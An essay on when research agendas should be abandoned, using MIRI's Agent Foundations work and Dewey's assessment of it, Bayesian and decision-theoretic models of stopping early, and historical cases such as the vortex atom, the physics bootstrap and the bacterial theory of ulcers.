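*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) describes this work as one of the most ambitious and controversial approaches to AI safety. Its supporters have disagreed about how it is supposed to help. Dewey reported that Open Philanthropy had spent more than 100 hours, including conversations with MIRI, trying to write a detailed case for the work, but had not produced one that its staff found persuasive.

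In the simple version of the argument that Dewey settled on, designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and decide will make many mistakes, and even minor ones in a very advanced system could be catastrophic. Dewey agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying and that some mistakes could be catastrophic, but doubted that MIRI's theory would help prevent them. Nobody seemed to have used a complete theoretical description of an ideal reasoner to find or fix a problem in a working AI system. The strongest example of such a description was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that learns from every computable hypothesis, and it had not been applied to real systems. A practical version of MIRI's theory might also need so many approximations that it would lose the properties that made the theory attractive.

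Dewey's second reason was that few AI researchers supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five of MIRI's papers. Some reviewers found a paper novel and impressive, but overall they saw little potential for reducing risk. Dewey conceded that MIRI's unusual way of writing might have put people off. The best evidence for this also came from Dewey, who believed that MIRI had made a very significant advance in decision theory, even though few professional philosophers had taken it up.

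Because of these doubts, Dewey gave a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help people build aligned AI if there were relatively little other alignment research. Dewey lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other research. Dewey was more hopeful about training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an approach that drew heavily on Paul Christiano's work.

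Both percentages assume that the theory matures, so they leave out whether it would mature in time, which MIRI later said was the decisive question. Suppose the theory had a 10% chance of maturing in time. On Dewey's estimate, its overall chance of helping significantly would be 1%. Someone who was sure that a mature theory would help significantly would put the overall chance at 10%, while agreeing with Dewey about the deadline.

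Dewey did not recommend closing the programme, because he thought a 10% chance of solving such an important problem was worth something and few other funders would pay for the work. MIRI seemed to him about the right size to keep gathering evidence. A commenter quoted in *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's highly reliable agent design work* a related argument by Victoria Krakovna, that MIRI's research rested on a combination of assumptions no other group was exploring, so a field uncertain about its assumptions should want somebody to do that research.

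Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test of theory's usefulness, because it mostly combined ideas that AI researchers were already using. He thought better examples were the theories of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, which gave engineers the right concepts for a problem and a way to tell whether they were making progress. He also said that MIRI's aim was to avoid early design choices that cause trouble for decades, not to prove that AI code was free of bugs. His example of such a choice was the way the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which is still a major source of security flaws. The work of Shannon and Turing shows that basic theory can be very useful, but people remember it because it worked. Estimating a new theory's chances would also require counting the forgotten ones.

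Another commenter complained that Christiano's approach looked more promising only because fewer people had examined it. Christiano answered that it was concrete enough for others to criticize, and that many of its problems would eventually arise for MIRI too.

*What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) criticized Open Philanthropy for spending so little on the people who had first made the case for AI risk. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 and $3.75 million in 2017, the same year it gave OpenAI $30 million. Ngo accused Dewey of deferring to researchers who did not yet take the dangers of AGI seriously. This is only partly fair, because Dewey gave most weight to Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and described them as understanding why alignment mattered. But Ngo also notes that these advisers included Christiano and Dario Amodei, who both worked at OpenAI, so some of the most influential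 advisers were pursuing a rival approach.

Events have favoured Dewey on one point. He thought the theory was especially unlikely to apply if advanced AI came soon and resembled the machine learning of 2017. In *Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), Ngo agrees that developers have come much closer to AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, but thinks a theory of intelligence could still help people align neural networks built without one. If so, the success of deep learning is stronger evidence against the hope of replacing gradient descent than against Agent Foundations.

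Readers of Ngo's first essay were divided. One doubted that anything as complicated as intelligence could have a simple theory like those of physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin, and that a subject nobody understands always looks messy. The most telling doubt came from an early contributor to the field, whose main result appeared in a paper on how programs can cooperate by reasoning about each other. This person loved the subject as mathematics and philosophy, but did not think it had much to do with aligning the AI systems companies were now building.

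The argument has lasted partly because the two sides have not agreed on a test. In 2017, Dewey suggested testing such theories by trying to use them to explain or fix problems in existing AI systems. Success would have been strong evidence that the theories were relevant to those systems. Failure would have been weaker evidence that they were not, since supporters could reasonably say the theories were unfinished.

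### The claims that remain open

Both of MIRI's decisions bear mainly on the schedule claim. Outsiders can learn almost nothing about comparison from the 2020 decision, because MIRI was as gloomy about its rivals as about its own project. Sufficiency remained untested, since MIRI never found the new foundations for optimization it was looking for. The existence and method claims are also in doubt, but how much is unclear. A flaw in the theory might mean that no such foundations exist or that MIRI looked for them in the wrong way, while poor execution would count against neither claim.

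Comparison with other work mattered more for Agent Foundations, because MIRI had come to think that policy work was a better use of its effort. Dewey's assessment also compared the research with alternatives, and considered whether it would be sufficient. Neither MIRI's decision nor Dewey's assessment showed that a complete theory of good reasoning is impossible or that mathematics is the wrong way to find one. Logical induction is modest evidence that researchers can work out at least part of such a theory.

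Outsiders can check that evidence. They can read the proofs, dispute their relevance and continue the work, as Ngo did. They know little more about the 2017 programme than its aims, the names of the people who started it, its preferred programming language (Haskell) and Soares's verdict. They do not know which programs MIRI wrote, which alignment problems it reproduced in software, or whether its attempts kept failing at the same point. Without these details, they cannot judge which of Soares's three causes is most likely.

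Secrecy may have contributed to the failure. Demski, who came away from MIRI feeling burned out on highly secretive work, had the impression that secrecy slows research significantly because secret work doesn't get the feedback that public work does. Soares had predicted the opposite. If Demski is right, MIRI's secrecy was partly responsible for the slow progress that led it to stop the programme, and an open version might have gone faster. MIRI never ran an open version, so the two can't be compared.

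The original case for secrecy also depended on the timeline. In 2018 Soares wrote that the danger of helping AI developers mattered less if AGI was close, since a new theory would have little time to influence them, but was not willing to rely on that. By the autumn of 2023, most of the MIRI researchers polled expected AGI within ten years, which by Soares's reasoning was a reason to worry less about publishing.

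## Why stopping early leaves the cause of failure unknown

When MIRI gave up its 2017 programme, Soares did not know whether poor execution, a hard domain or a flawed theory had held it back. Slow progress could not settle the question, because all three make slow progress likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how little it settles:

P(cause | slow progress) = P(cause) × P(slow progress | cause) ÷ P(slow progress)

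The figures in the table are invented. They include a fourth possibility, that the agenda is sound and its problem is easy, in which case the agenda would usually advance quickly.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of slow progress | Probability after slow progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed theory | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Hard domain | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| Poor execution | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
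| Sound and easy | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The probability that the theory is flawed and progress is slow is 0.40 × 0.95, or 0.38. The same product for the other three rows is 0.27, 0.18 and 0.02, so the total probability of slow progress is 0.85. If progress is slow, the probability that the theory is flawed is therefore 0.38 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.45.

Whatever the starting probabilities, slow progress nearly eliminates the easy case and barely changes the odds among the other three. A flawed theory is only slightly more likely than a hard domain to produce slow progress (0.95 against 0.90), so seeing slow progress raises the odds of a flawed theory against a hard domain by about 6%. Some flawed theories look productive for years. If that were common, slow progress would be weak evidence that the theory was sound.

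A discriminating test does much better. Suppose the group applies its method to a small problem whose answer it already knows. The problem is small, so the difficulty of the whole domain matters less, and even a clumsy team will often get through it. A flawed theory will usually fail. Starting from the probabilities after slow progress, the test changes them as follows:

| Explanation | Chance of passing | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
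|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed theory | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Hard domain | 0.7 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| Poor execution | 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Sound and easy | 0.9 | 0.05 | below 0.01 |

One test moves the probability of a flawed theory from 0.45 to either 0.10 or 0.71. It doesn't help distinguish a hard domain from poor execution, and the odds between them stay at three to two because both give the same chance of passing. A second team would have to attempt the same problem with the same means to distinguish those two. If a group stops because progress is slow and runs neither test, the probabilities stay as they were in the first table.

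### What more years would add

As with Lakatos's research programmes, years without a result count against an agenda, but only gradually. Say that a sound agenda produces a visible result in 30% of years and an unsound one in 5%, and that the two are equally likely at the start. After three years without a result, the probability that the agenda is sound is

0.7³ ÷ (0.7³ + 0.95³) ≈ 0.29

The probability that an agenda is sound is 29% after three years without results and under 5% after ten. A funder who closes every agenda that has produced nothing after three years will close 34% of the sound ones, compared with 3% for a funder who waits ten. The funder who stops at three years also misses any later evidence, and a single result in the fourth year would raise the probability from 29% to about 71%.

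Waiting for results reveals less when the domain is hard. Suppose a sound agenda on a hard problem produces a result in only 10% of years. After three years without a result, there is still a 46% chance that the agenda is sound, and after ten years the chance is 37%. The seven extra years of salaries would yield very little information. For such an agenda, a test on a small problem is likely to be cheaper and more informative than waiting.

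### The hot stove effect

People are much more likely to discover the mistake of continuing a bad agenda too long than that of dropping a good one too early, because a group that continues keeps producing evidence that the agenda is bad, while a group that stops produces no further evidence.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, worked out that people or organizations that learn by repeating whatever has succeeded become biased against options that at first look worse than they are. This bias is called the "hot stove effect" after a remark by Mark Twain, retold in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect and the tendency to rely on small samples*. Twain said that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove won't jump on one again, but won't jump on a cold one either.

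Suppose a field tries a hundred agendas, each worth 5 on some scale. Based on the first year's results, researchers rate half of them at 7 and half at 3, so the average rating is correct. They keep working on the agendas they rated 7, and later results bring those ratings down to 5. They stop working on the ones they rated 3, so those ratings stay at 3. The average rating is now 4, which is too low, and all of the error is in the abandoned agendas.

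Denrell and March proposed that an organization may avoid risky and novel projects even if it has no particular dislike of risk or change. A risky project is more likely to start badly by chance, and a novel one may start badly because nobody has had practice at it, so both are more likely to be dropped before their results improve.

Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners who keep trying an option they think poorly of, but less often. They still correct overestimates faster than underestimates, because they gather more evidence about the options they rate highly. A field that cuts an agenda from thirty researchers to three would therefore still tend to undervalue it.

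Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, and so does a poor memory for past failures. Denrell and March pointed out that these protections also make people more likely to persist with options that are bad in both the short and the long run. A rule of never giving up would have the same drawback.

### Why perfect calculation does not remove the problem

A careful researcher who knows that first-year results are unreliable could correct for part of the bias by rating the dropped agendas somewhat above 3. But they would still not know which ones deserved a second look, and finding out might not be worth the effort.

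*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) summarizes a result of this kind that the economist Michael Rothschild proved in 1974. A seller does not know how demand depends on price and can learn only by charging a price and seeing who buys. Rothschild showed that even the best possible policy does not, in general, guarantee that the seller will eventually learn the truth. The seller may settle on the worse price and charge it for ever without having miscalculated.

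The proof assumes a finite list of prices, an endless series of customers, and a seller who discounts the future, valuing later profits less than earlier ones. Harrison and colleagues call the discounting crucial in a later extension of the result to a continuous range of prices. *Choosing a Good Toolkit II* (2023) gives the more general version, for any choice among options whose results reveal nothing about one another. As long as the chooser discounts the future, the optimal policy always has some chance of settling on an inferior option.

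A simplified case shows why. An established method yields 1 unit a year. A new method yields 2 a year if it is good and nothing if it is bad, and a one-year trial would show which. Let p be the probability that it is good, and let each year's delay reduce the value of a reward by a tenth. The trial year yields 2p on average in place of 1. If the method turns out to be good, the extra unit in every later year is worth 9 in total at today's value. The trial is worthwhile if

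2p − 1 + 9p > 0

or when p is greater than 1/11, about 9%. Someone who thinks the chance is 5% should not run the trial, although in one case out of twenty they will be giving up a method twice as good as the one they keep. If each year's delay halves the value of a reward, the threshold rises to a third.

Real trials are noisier than this one. A run of bad luck can push the estimate for a good method below the threshold, and the experimenter then stops collecting the results that could have raised it again. With an endless future and no discounting, the benefits of learning would eventually outweigh any finite sacrifice it required, so it would make sense to continue. But researchers with a deadline have only a few years to use what they learn, which affects the choice much as heavy discounting would.

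Research is less of a trap than Rothschild's market for two reasons. Tools improve, so an agenda's prospects can change while nobody is working on it. Work on one agenda also often bears on another. For example, the 2026 studies of neurons raised doubts about how necessary sparse autoencoders are for language models. A dropped agenda can therefore benefit from evidence its own researchers did not collect.

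Harrison and colleagues also show how someone can collect data indefinitely and learn nothing. In one of their examples, the share of customers who buy at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. At a price of 1, half of the customers buy under both formulas. A seller who thinks the second formula is twice as likely as the first, and who wants the highest expected revenue from the next customer, will charge 1. More sales at that price can't change the seller's opinion, so the seller never learns whether the best price is about 0.78 or about 1.33.

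Another year of slow work on a stalled agenda is often like another day at that price, because the competing explanations predict nearly the same thing. In the pricing problem, the seller can avoid prices at which the two formulas agree. Harrison and colleagues prove that the beliefs of a seller who always does this approach the truth exponentially fast. They also describe two modified policies whose total expected loss, compared with a seller who knew the right formula from the start, never exceeds a fixed bound. People can thus learn with little loss if they choose what to try with learning in mind.

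### Communities that agree too soon

Other researchers may copy one group's premature decision rather than correct it. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman describes four medical researchers choosing between an old treatment they understand well and a new one that may be better. They put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two try the new one.

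Suppose the new treatment is better but both trials go slightly badly, each giving a result that had a 40% chance if the treatment was better and a 60% chance if it was worse. When the four researchers share their results, their probabilities that it is better fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. All four now think the new treatment is probably worse, so none of them tries it again, and they learn nothing more about it from further work on the old one. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about the other trial, their probability would have been about 0.56, and they would have run another trial of the new treatment.

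Zollman then simulated larger groups, in which researchers repeatedly chose a method and saw the results of those they were connected to. Groups in which everyone saw everyone else's results agreed fastest but were the most likely to agree on the inferior method. A ring, in which each researcher saw the results of only two neighbours, was the most reliable of the three arrangements Zollman first compared. When only one researcher was still using the better method, a highly connected group of six was almost three times as likely as a sparsely connected one to have nobody using it in the next round. One influential study may have similarly led researchers to abandon the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers.

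These results do not justify the kind of secrecy MIRI practised. In the ring, every result still reaches two other people who can act on it, whereas a group that shares nothing cannot exchange corrections with others.

The effect is also more limited than it first appeared. In Zollman's simulations the old method succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, a difference that is extremely hard to detect. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) varied the new method's success rate up to 70%, the number of researchers from 4 to 100, and the number of trials in each round from 1 to 6,000. Sparse communication helped only when there were few researchers, little data in each round and a small difference between the methods. Otherwise it only slowed researchers down. Many AI alignment agendas have few researchers and few clear results, so they could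 meet these conditions, but nobody knows how much they differ in merit from their rivals.

There are other protections besides restricting communication. Rosenstock and colleagues describe a later version of Zollman's model in which it helps if researchers begin with strong opinions that are hard to shift. Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared connectivity with four other influences, including the size of the community and the strength of its members' prior beliefs. They found several ways to make a community more accurate, but the gains often required a lot of extra resources, which is a serious drawback under a deadline.

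What researchers tell one another matters as well as how many people they talk to. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated a dispute between two eighteenth-century theories of burning. One held that a burning substance gives off phlogiston and should become lighter, the other that it takes up oxygen and should become heavier. Eight simulated researchers observed how much gas was taken up, on which the theories initially agreed, and eight observed the change in weight, on which they disagreed.

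In the simulated world, burning made things heavier. When the two groups exchanged only what each theory predicted, the group observing gas came to favour phlogiston and the group observing weight came to favour oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favoured each theory, both groups chose oxygen, because the gas observers relied on colleagues who had seen the decisive evidence. The gas observers would probably have stayed with phlogiston if those colleagues had left the field before reporting what they thought. But sharing opinions can also mislead, since a group's opinion can spread just as easily when its decisive-looking evidence is misleading by chance.

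### What leaves with the people

A paper usually reports what a group found, but it seldom records which attempts failed because of a programming error, which ones nearly worked, or what the group meant to try next. Members of the group remember these details or keep them in private notes. Once they take other jobs, they forget them, and nobody replaces the people who left.

Meyer and Zwiebel's *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (2007) models an extreme version of this loss. An organization faces a series of related opportunities and can judge each one more precisely if it accepted the one before, but any rejection returns its information to the starting level. Real groups leave papers and software behind, so they don't lose everything at once. Still, an organization that has stopped doing a kind of work does become worse at judging whether to start again.

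The loss also distorts the evidence that survives. The council's bores miss half the time, so its four dry holes left about a 6% chance of an aquifer. But if the foreman remembers that two of the bores jammed well above the planned depth, only the other two holes count as evidence, and the probability is 20%. If he retires and the minutes record only "four dry holes", the next council will reasonably believe the 6% figure.

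Restarting an agenda also takes more resources than continuing it. In the example of the new method that might yield 2 units a year, one more trial was worthwhile if the chance of success was above 9%. If the team has dispersed and rebuilding it takes 2 units before the trial can begin, the threshold rises to 27%. An agenda with a 15% chance of success is therefore worth another year while its team is together but not after the team has dispersed, even though its scientific prospects are the same.

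### How a decline confirms itself

Falling support also affects the results by which people later judge an agenda. In the earlier example, a sound agenda produces a visible result in 30% of years and an unsound one in 5%. After three years without a result, the probability that the agenda is sound is 29%. Half of the staff then leave, which halves the chance of a visible result in either case, and three more years pass without one.

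Someone who ignores the departures and treats these as another three ordinary years will now put the probability at 14%, while someone who allows for the smaller team will put it at 21%. The first person is more likely to cut the budget again, which makes results even scarcer over the next few years, and to count those years against the agenda too.

The error is larger if the agenda closes. Seven years later, people may remember it as something that "never went anywhere in ten years", even though nobody worked on it for the last seven. Ten years of work without results would have brought the probability below 5%, but after only three years of work the evidence still supports 29%.

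The first doubts may still have been right. An agenda that loses its staff produces less and less whether or not it was sound, so the decline can't show which it was. A historian who wants to know has to look at what happened before the money and the people left.

### When ignorance is worth accepting

Groups may not always need to find out why their work failed before they stop. In an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against treating the search for more evidence as a virtue in itself: "Evidence is often costly, and worse, slow." People sometimes call for another study because they don't want to accept what they already know. Yudkowsky also recognizes the opposite temptation, to stop looking because one would rather not learn how well a plan worked.

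Rothschild's problem supports the objection, because the seller who settles on the worse price is following the policy that maximizes expected profit, so forcing more experiments would lower that profit. A research group in the same position should stop when the answer would not change what it does next, or when finding out would take more time or money than the improvement is likely to be worth. A researcher with three years left, a better use for them, and no plan to return to the agenda has little reason to spend a year finding out whether the theory or the execution was at fault.

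But the value of an answer depends on how many people can use it. Suppose ten groups use the established method, which yields 1 unit a year, and all of them could switch to the new one if a single group tried it and published a good result. The trial still takes one group a year, but the later gains are ten times as large. It is now worthwhile when 2p − 1 + 90p is above zero, or when p exceeds about 1%. If p is between about 1% and 9%, a group acting for itself is right to stop, even though the ten together would do better if one of them continued.

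Economists call this a public goods problem. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, applies it to research, where one person bears the burden of exploring an option that may be inferior and the whole group benefits from the findings, so individuals may explore less than would be best for everyone. *Be My Guinea Pig* (Boyce, Bruner and McKee 2009) gives some support to this from a laboratory experiment. Pairs of players could see the results when either of them tried an uncertain option, so each had a reason to wait for the other. The players undervalued information. When only one of them tried the option in the first round, at least 96% of the time it was the player theory predicted, which suggests that the other was deliberately waiting. Funders can see the same incentive in any field where results are public, though a scientific field differs from two people playing for small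 sums.

The cause of failure also matters to other groups, even when it makes no difference to the one that is stopping. If the theory was flawed, nobody should repeat the work. If the execution was poor, a better team could try now, and if the domain was too hard, someone should look again when the tools improve. In the example at the start of this section, a stalled agenda would pass the discriminating test about 44% of the time, so there is a substantial chance that the test would give a second group good reason to take up an agenda it would otherwise have avoided. This is a reason to run the test, which may take a few weeks, but not necessarily to continue the agenda.

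Sometimes a whole field should also accept not knowing the cause of failure. Researchers who share a deadline may all run out of time to use the answer. With only one year left after the trial, it would be worthwhile for a single group if the probability exceeded about 34%, and for ten groups if it exceeded about 9%. Both thresholds are much higher than with unlimited time. The benefit also shrinks if the other groups lack the skills to use the new method, or if a rival method already works so well that nobody would switch. Some agendas also have no small problem on which to test the theory, so the smallest informative experiment would require almost as many resources as the whole agenda.

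## Five scientific theories whose abandonment can be checked

It is too early to know whether MIRI or Google DeepMind gave up something that would have worked. Older cases are easier to judge, because scientists have since learned whether the abandoned theories were true, or at least useful. The five cases here come from physics, medicine, cosmology and computer science. One of them, the bootstrap in physics, took two related forms.

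### Atoms as rings in a fluid

In 1867 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are vortex rings, like smoke rings, in a frictionless fluid that fills all space. His friend Peter Guthrie Tait had just shown him smoke rings in Edinburgh. Thomson also knew of Hermann von Helmholtz's proof that nothing can create or destroy a vortex ring in such a fluid, which would explain why atoms last. Rings can vibrate only in certain ways, which might explain why each element gives off light of particular colours. Thomson thought a sodium atom might be two linked rings, because sodium's yellow light consists of two lines close together.

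*The Vortex Atom* (Kragh, 2002) follows the vortex atom theory until about 1898. Physicists, most of them British, applied it to gases, chemical bonds and the periodic table, but its agreement with experiment was nearly always qualitative. The mathematics was extremely hard, and Tait estimated that a full analysis of two colliding vortex rings might occupy the best mathematicians in Europe for two or three generations. *Fundamental Theories and Epistemic Shifts* (Kragh, 2017) reports that Tait also wrote that physicists must reject the theory at once if anyone showed it could not explain gravity. Nobody derived gravity from vortices or showed that doing so was impossible.

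Thomson seems to have given up the theory around 1887. After trying for years to prove that a vortex ring is stable, he had concluded that it is not. An unstable ring can't be a permanent atom, so a proof of instability would have refuted the theory, but in 1904 he wrote that part of his argument was still unpublished. He also complained that the theory had not helped him explain electrical, chemical or gravitational forces. J. J. Thomson, who was no relation and later discovered the electron, had given it up by about 1890, possibly because it had failed to explain gases, but he wrote some years later that he knew of no phenomenon the theory was "manifestly incapable" of explaining.

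By then there was a good deal of evidence against simple vortex rings. Sound travels faster in a hot gas because the gas molecules move faster, but a vortex ring slows down when it gains energy. In 1896 George FitzGerald calculated that a mercury atom, if it was a ring, would have about 2,800 times the volume of a hydrogen atom, which disagreed with experiment. But FitzGerald answered each difficulty by suggesting another shape, such as a thick ring, a sphere or a worm-like vortex. Kragh points out that the theory could have accounted for any atomic weight of chlorine.

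Kragh calls the outcome "abandonment by exhaustion", because physicists left for lack of progress and no experiment had clearly proved the theory wrong. They judged it intractable, and it later turned out to be false. Atoms consist of electrons around a nucleus and there is no such fluid, so another twenty years of calculation would not have saved the theory. Even so, J. J. Thomson adapted his stability calculations for vortex rings to a model of the atom made of electrons, and Tait's study of knotted vortices became part of the mathematical theory of knots.

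### The bootstrap in physics

Around 1960 physicists were discovering more and more particles affected by the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together, but they had no good theory of that force. In their usual framework, quantum field theory, they calculated answers as a series of corrections that shrink only if the force is weak.

Geoffrey Chew, at Berkeley, wanted to do without fields. He and his colleagues worked directly with the S-matrix, the set of quantities that gives the probability of each possible outcome of a collision. The S-matrix has to satisfy general principles, such as that probabilities add up to one and that effects don't come before their causes. According to the bootstrap conjecture, only one S-matrix satisfies all the principles, so the principles alone determine the mass and charge of every strongly interacting particle.

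*From S-matrix theory to strings* (van Leeuwen, 2024) describes a typical calculation. Two particles called pions attract each other by exchanging a third, the rho meson, and this attraction can bind two pions into a rho meson. The rho's mass therefore helps determine a force that determines the rho's mass, and there may be only one value for which the assumed and calculated masses agree. In practice, physicists used some measured values as inputs and usually ignored collisions that produce additional particles. Chew said they would never have a complete solution, because they would have to consider all the strongly interacting particles at once.

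Interest collapsed after 1973, when David Gross, Frank Wilczek and David Politzer showed that some field theories describe a force that becomes weak at short distances, where the usual corrections do shrink. Their result soon led to quantum chromodynamics (QCD), the theory of quarks and the gluons that bind them. QCD also undermined the bootstrap's central claim. Gross explains in *Asymptotic Freedom and the Emergence of QCD* that QCD belongs to an infinite family of consistent theories, each with an S-matrix that satisfies all the principles.

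The principles were sound, and QCD satisfies them too, so physicists could keep using them after giving up the idea that the principles had only one solution. *On-Shell Unitarity Bootstrap for QCD Amplitudes* notes that practical difficulties had prevented earlier physicists from calculating much with the requirement that probabilities add up to one. Later researchers overcame these difficulties by building complicated results from simpler ones, and used the method to calculate collisions between gluons in QCD, the theory that had displaced the bootstrap. String theory also grew out of S-matrix research.

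More recently, physicists have revived the bootstrap with a more modest goal. In *Snowmass White Paper*, Kruczenski, Penedones and van Rees (2022) call the old hope "far too optimistic" and say researchers now map the range of S-matrices that the principles allow. Researchers write down a general formula with many adjustable numbers, impose the principles, and use a computer to find, for example, the strongest interaction still possible. They can then check whether a given theory lies at the edge of the permitted range. Researchers were still extending this work in 2026, as *Bounds on scattering amplitudes of non-identical scalar particles in 4d* shows.

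Field theory had been through a similar cycle. Gross, who was a student at Berkeley in the 1960s, thinks American physicists abandoned it mainly because they could not calculate with it. Chew called it "sterile with respect to the strong interactions" without claiming that it was necessarily wrong. In the Soviet Union, however, Lev Landau believed he had refuted it. He and his colleagues had calculated that in electrodynamics the force between particles vanishes if the theory is assumed to hold at arbitrarily short distances. Other field theories they looked at behaved the same way, and they concluded that all of them must. In 1964 two Soviet physicists, Vanyashin and Terentev, found a case with the opposite behaviour, which would make QCD possible nine years later, but they dismissed the result as absurd.

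The second form of the bootstrap, now called the conformal bootstrap, arose in the study of critical points, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism. Near this temperature, quantities such as the magnetization follow power laws whose exponents physicists want to calculate. In the early 1970s Alexander Migdal, Alexander Polyakov and others tried to calculate them from symmetry and consistency alone. Migdal called the procedure a bootstrap, presumably after Chew's.

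Rychkov (2025), in *Conformal bootstrap*, recounts how quickly interest faded. From 1971 Kenneth Wilson developed a rival method, the renormalization group, which in his words was "both easier to use and more versatile". Wilson said in his 1982 Nobel lecture that he was unenthusiastic about the bootstrap because its calculations relied on an infinite series that might not converge, though he admitted that nobody had tested this. Polyakov had already proposed a version without the series in 1974. He and two colleagues used the approach to solve many two-dimensional problems in 1984, but warned that problems in three or more dimensions were too complicated to solve exactly.

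The revival began in 2006, when Riccardo Rattazzi and Slava Rychkov wanted to know whether a proposed theory of the Higgs boson was possible. They needed only to find the largest value that one of the theory's numbers could take, without solving the theory itself. They worked out that in any consistent theory, a sum of certain curves, each multiplied by a positive weight, has to add up to a flat line. Nearly all the available curves bend upwards in the middle, and these alone cannot add up to a flat line. The sum must therefore include at least one of the few that bend downwards, and those occur only when the number is below about 3.6.

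They were lucky that two other physicists had published the formula for the curves in 2001. They also noticed that linear programming, a standard computer method for problems with many inequalities, could give stricter limits. Within about ten years, according to *EPFL Lectures on Conformal Field Theory in D>= 3 Dimensions* (2016), the conformal bootstrap had produced the most precise exponents for the three-dimensional Ising model, a simplified model of a magnet. Polyakov's 1974 paper had 21 citations in one physics database in 2006 and has more than 500 now.

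Physicists in the 1970s were right that the renormalization group was the better tool. But its success was evidence only that it was better, and Wilson's doubt about convergence applied to one method of calculation. Neither counted against the idea that consistency strongly restricts the exponents.

### Bacteria and stomach ulcers

In 1954 the American gastroenterologist E. D. Palmer published a study of the stomach linings of 1,180 people. About a fifth were healthy and the rest had stomach or bowel complaints. Palmer found no bacteria in any of the linings, which seemed to refute the theory that bacteria cause peptic ulcers (sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine).

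The bacteria were probably there, but Palmer's staining method was unsuitable for showing spiral bacteria. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) point out in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* that Freedberg and Barron had already warned about this method, and that Palmer cited their paper.

A large sample could not make up for the wrong stain, just as the council could not learn much by drilling three bores with one inadequate rig. Suppose a reader initially gave a 50% chance that stomach bacteria were common, and a 20% chance that the stain could not show them. Even if bacteria were common, there would be at least a 20% chance of finding none, however many people Palmer examined. After a negative result, the reader should therefore still give at least a 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 17%, chance that bacteria were common. For a reader who took the warning seriously and put the chance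 of an unsuitable stain at 80%, that minimum rises to 44%.

In 1979 the Australian pathologist Robin Warren began to notice curved bacteria in stomach samples, more often where the lining was inflamed. Barry Marshall joined him, and in 1982 they identified the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*. Marshall swallowed some to show that it causes inflammation. Santos-Dutra, da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Helicobacter pylori*, quote his explanation that nobody else in the world could have given informed consent. Later work established that the bacterium is the main cause of peptic ulcers, which antibiotics can cure. Warren and Marshall received the Nobel Prize in 2005.

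People usually blame Palmer for the thirty-year delay. Radomski and colleagues tested this by searching English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer's study. Of the 162 papers they analysed, four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed it in any detail. Words containing "acid" appeared in 145. Bacteria may have received more attention in other languages or in papers outside the database, but the bacterial theory had clearly lost most of its support before Palmer published.

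The theory that bacteria cause ulcers had lost support for several reasons. Earlier researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others could not reproduce their results. One of the earlier researchers, Edward Rosenow, thought the infection began in places such as the teeth and tonsils, and recommended removing the infected parts. There was also evidence for other explanations. Surgeons had found that cutting the nerve that controls stomach acid relieved ulcers, and experiments had shown that enough acid could cause ulcers by itself. Many doctors also suspected stress, particularly after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War.

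Palmer's result therefore looks more like confirmation of a choice researchers had already made, so the episode doesn't illustrate Zollman's models well, in which one misleading result spreads too quickly through a well-connected community. Researchers had stopped pursuing the theory because other approaches offered treatments, and a flawed study then made it look as if they had stopped because the theory was false.

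### A universe that always looks the same

In 1948 Hermann Bondi, Thomas Gold and Fred Hoyle proposed that the universe has no beginning. In their steady-state theory, galaxies move apart, but new matter slowly appears and forms new galaxies in the gaps, so the universe looks much the same at every time. The theory made the unusually risky prediction that the past should look like the present. Astronomers can see the past because light and radio waves from distant objects left them long ago.

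At Cambridge, Martin Ryle tested this by counting radio sources. If similar sources are spread evenly through space that is not expanding, a source that appears four times fainter is twice as far away. A sphere of twice the radius has eight times the volume, so a survey that reaches sources four times fainter should find eight times as many. In general,

N(brighter than S) ∝ S^(−3/2)

where S is the brightness a source must have to be counted. In a steady-state universe the expansion dims distant sources further, so the survey should find fewer than eight times as many.

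In 1955 Ryle's group reported more sources than this, with an exponent of about −3. That would mean 64 times as many sources and implied that they had been far more common in the past. But the telescope had merged many faint sources, and a group in Sydney with a different instrument did not find such a large excess. Defenders of the steady state were right to reject the 1955 result. Better surveys around 1961 gave an exponent of about −1.8, or roughly twelve times as many sources. This much smaller excess was still inconsistent with the theory, unless our part of the universe happened to have unusually few nearby sources.

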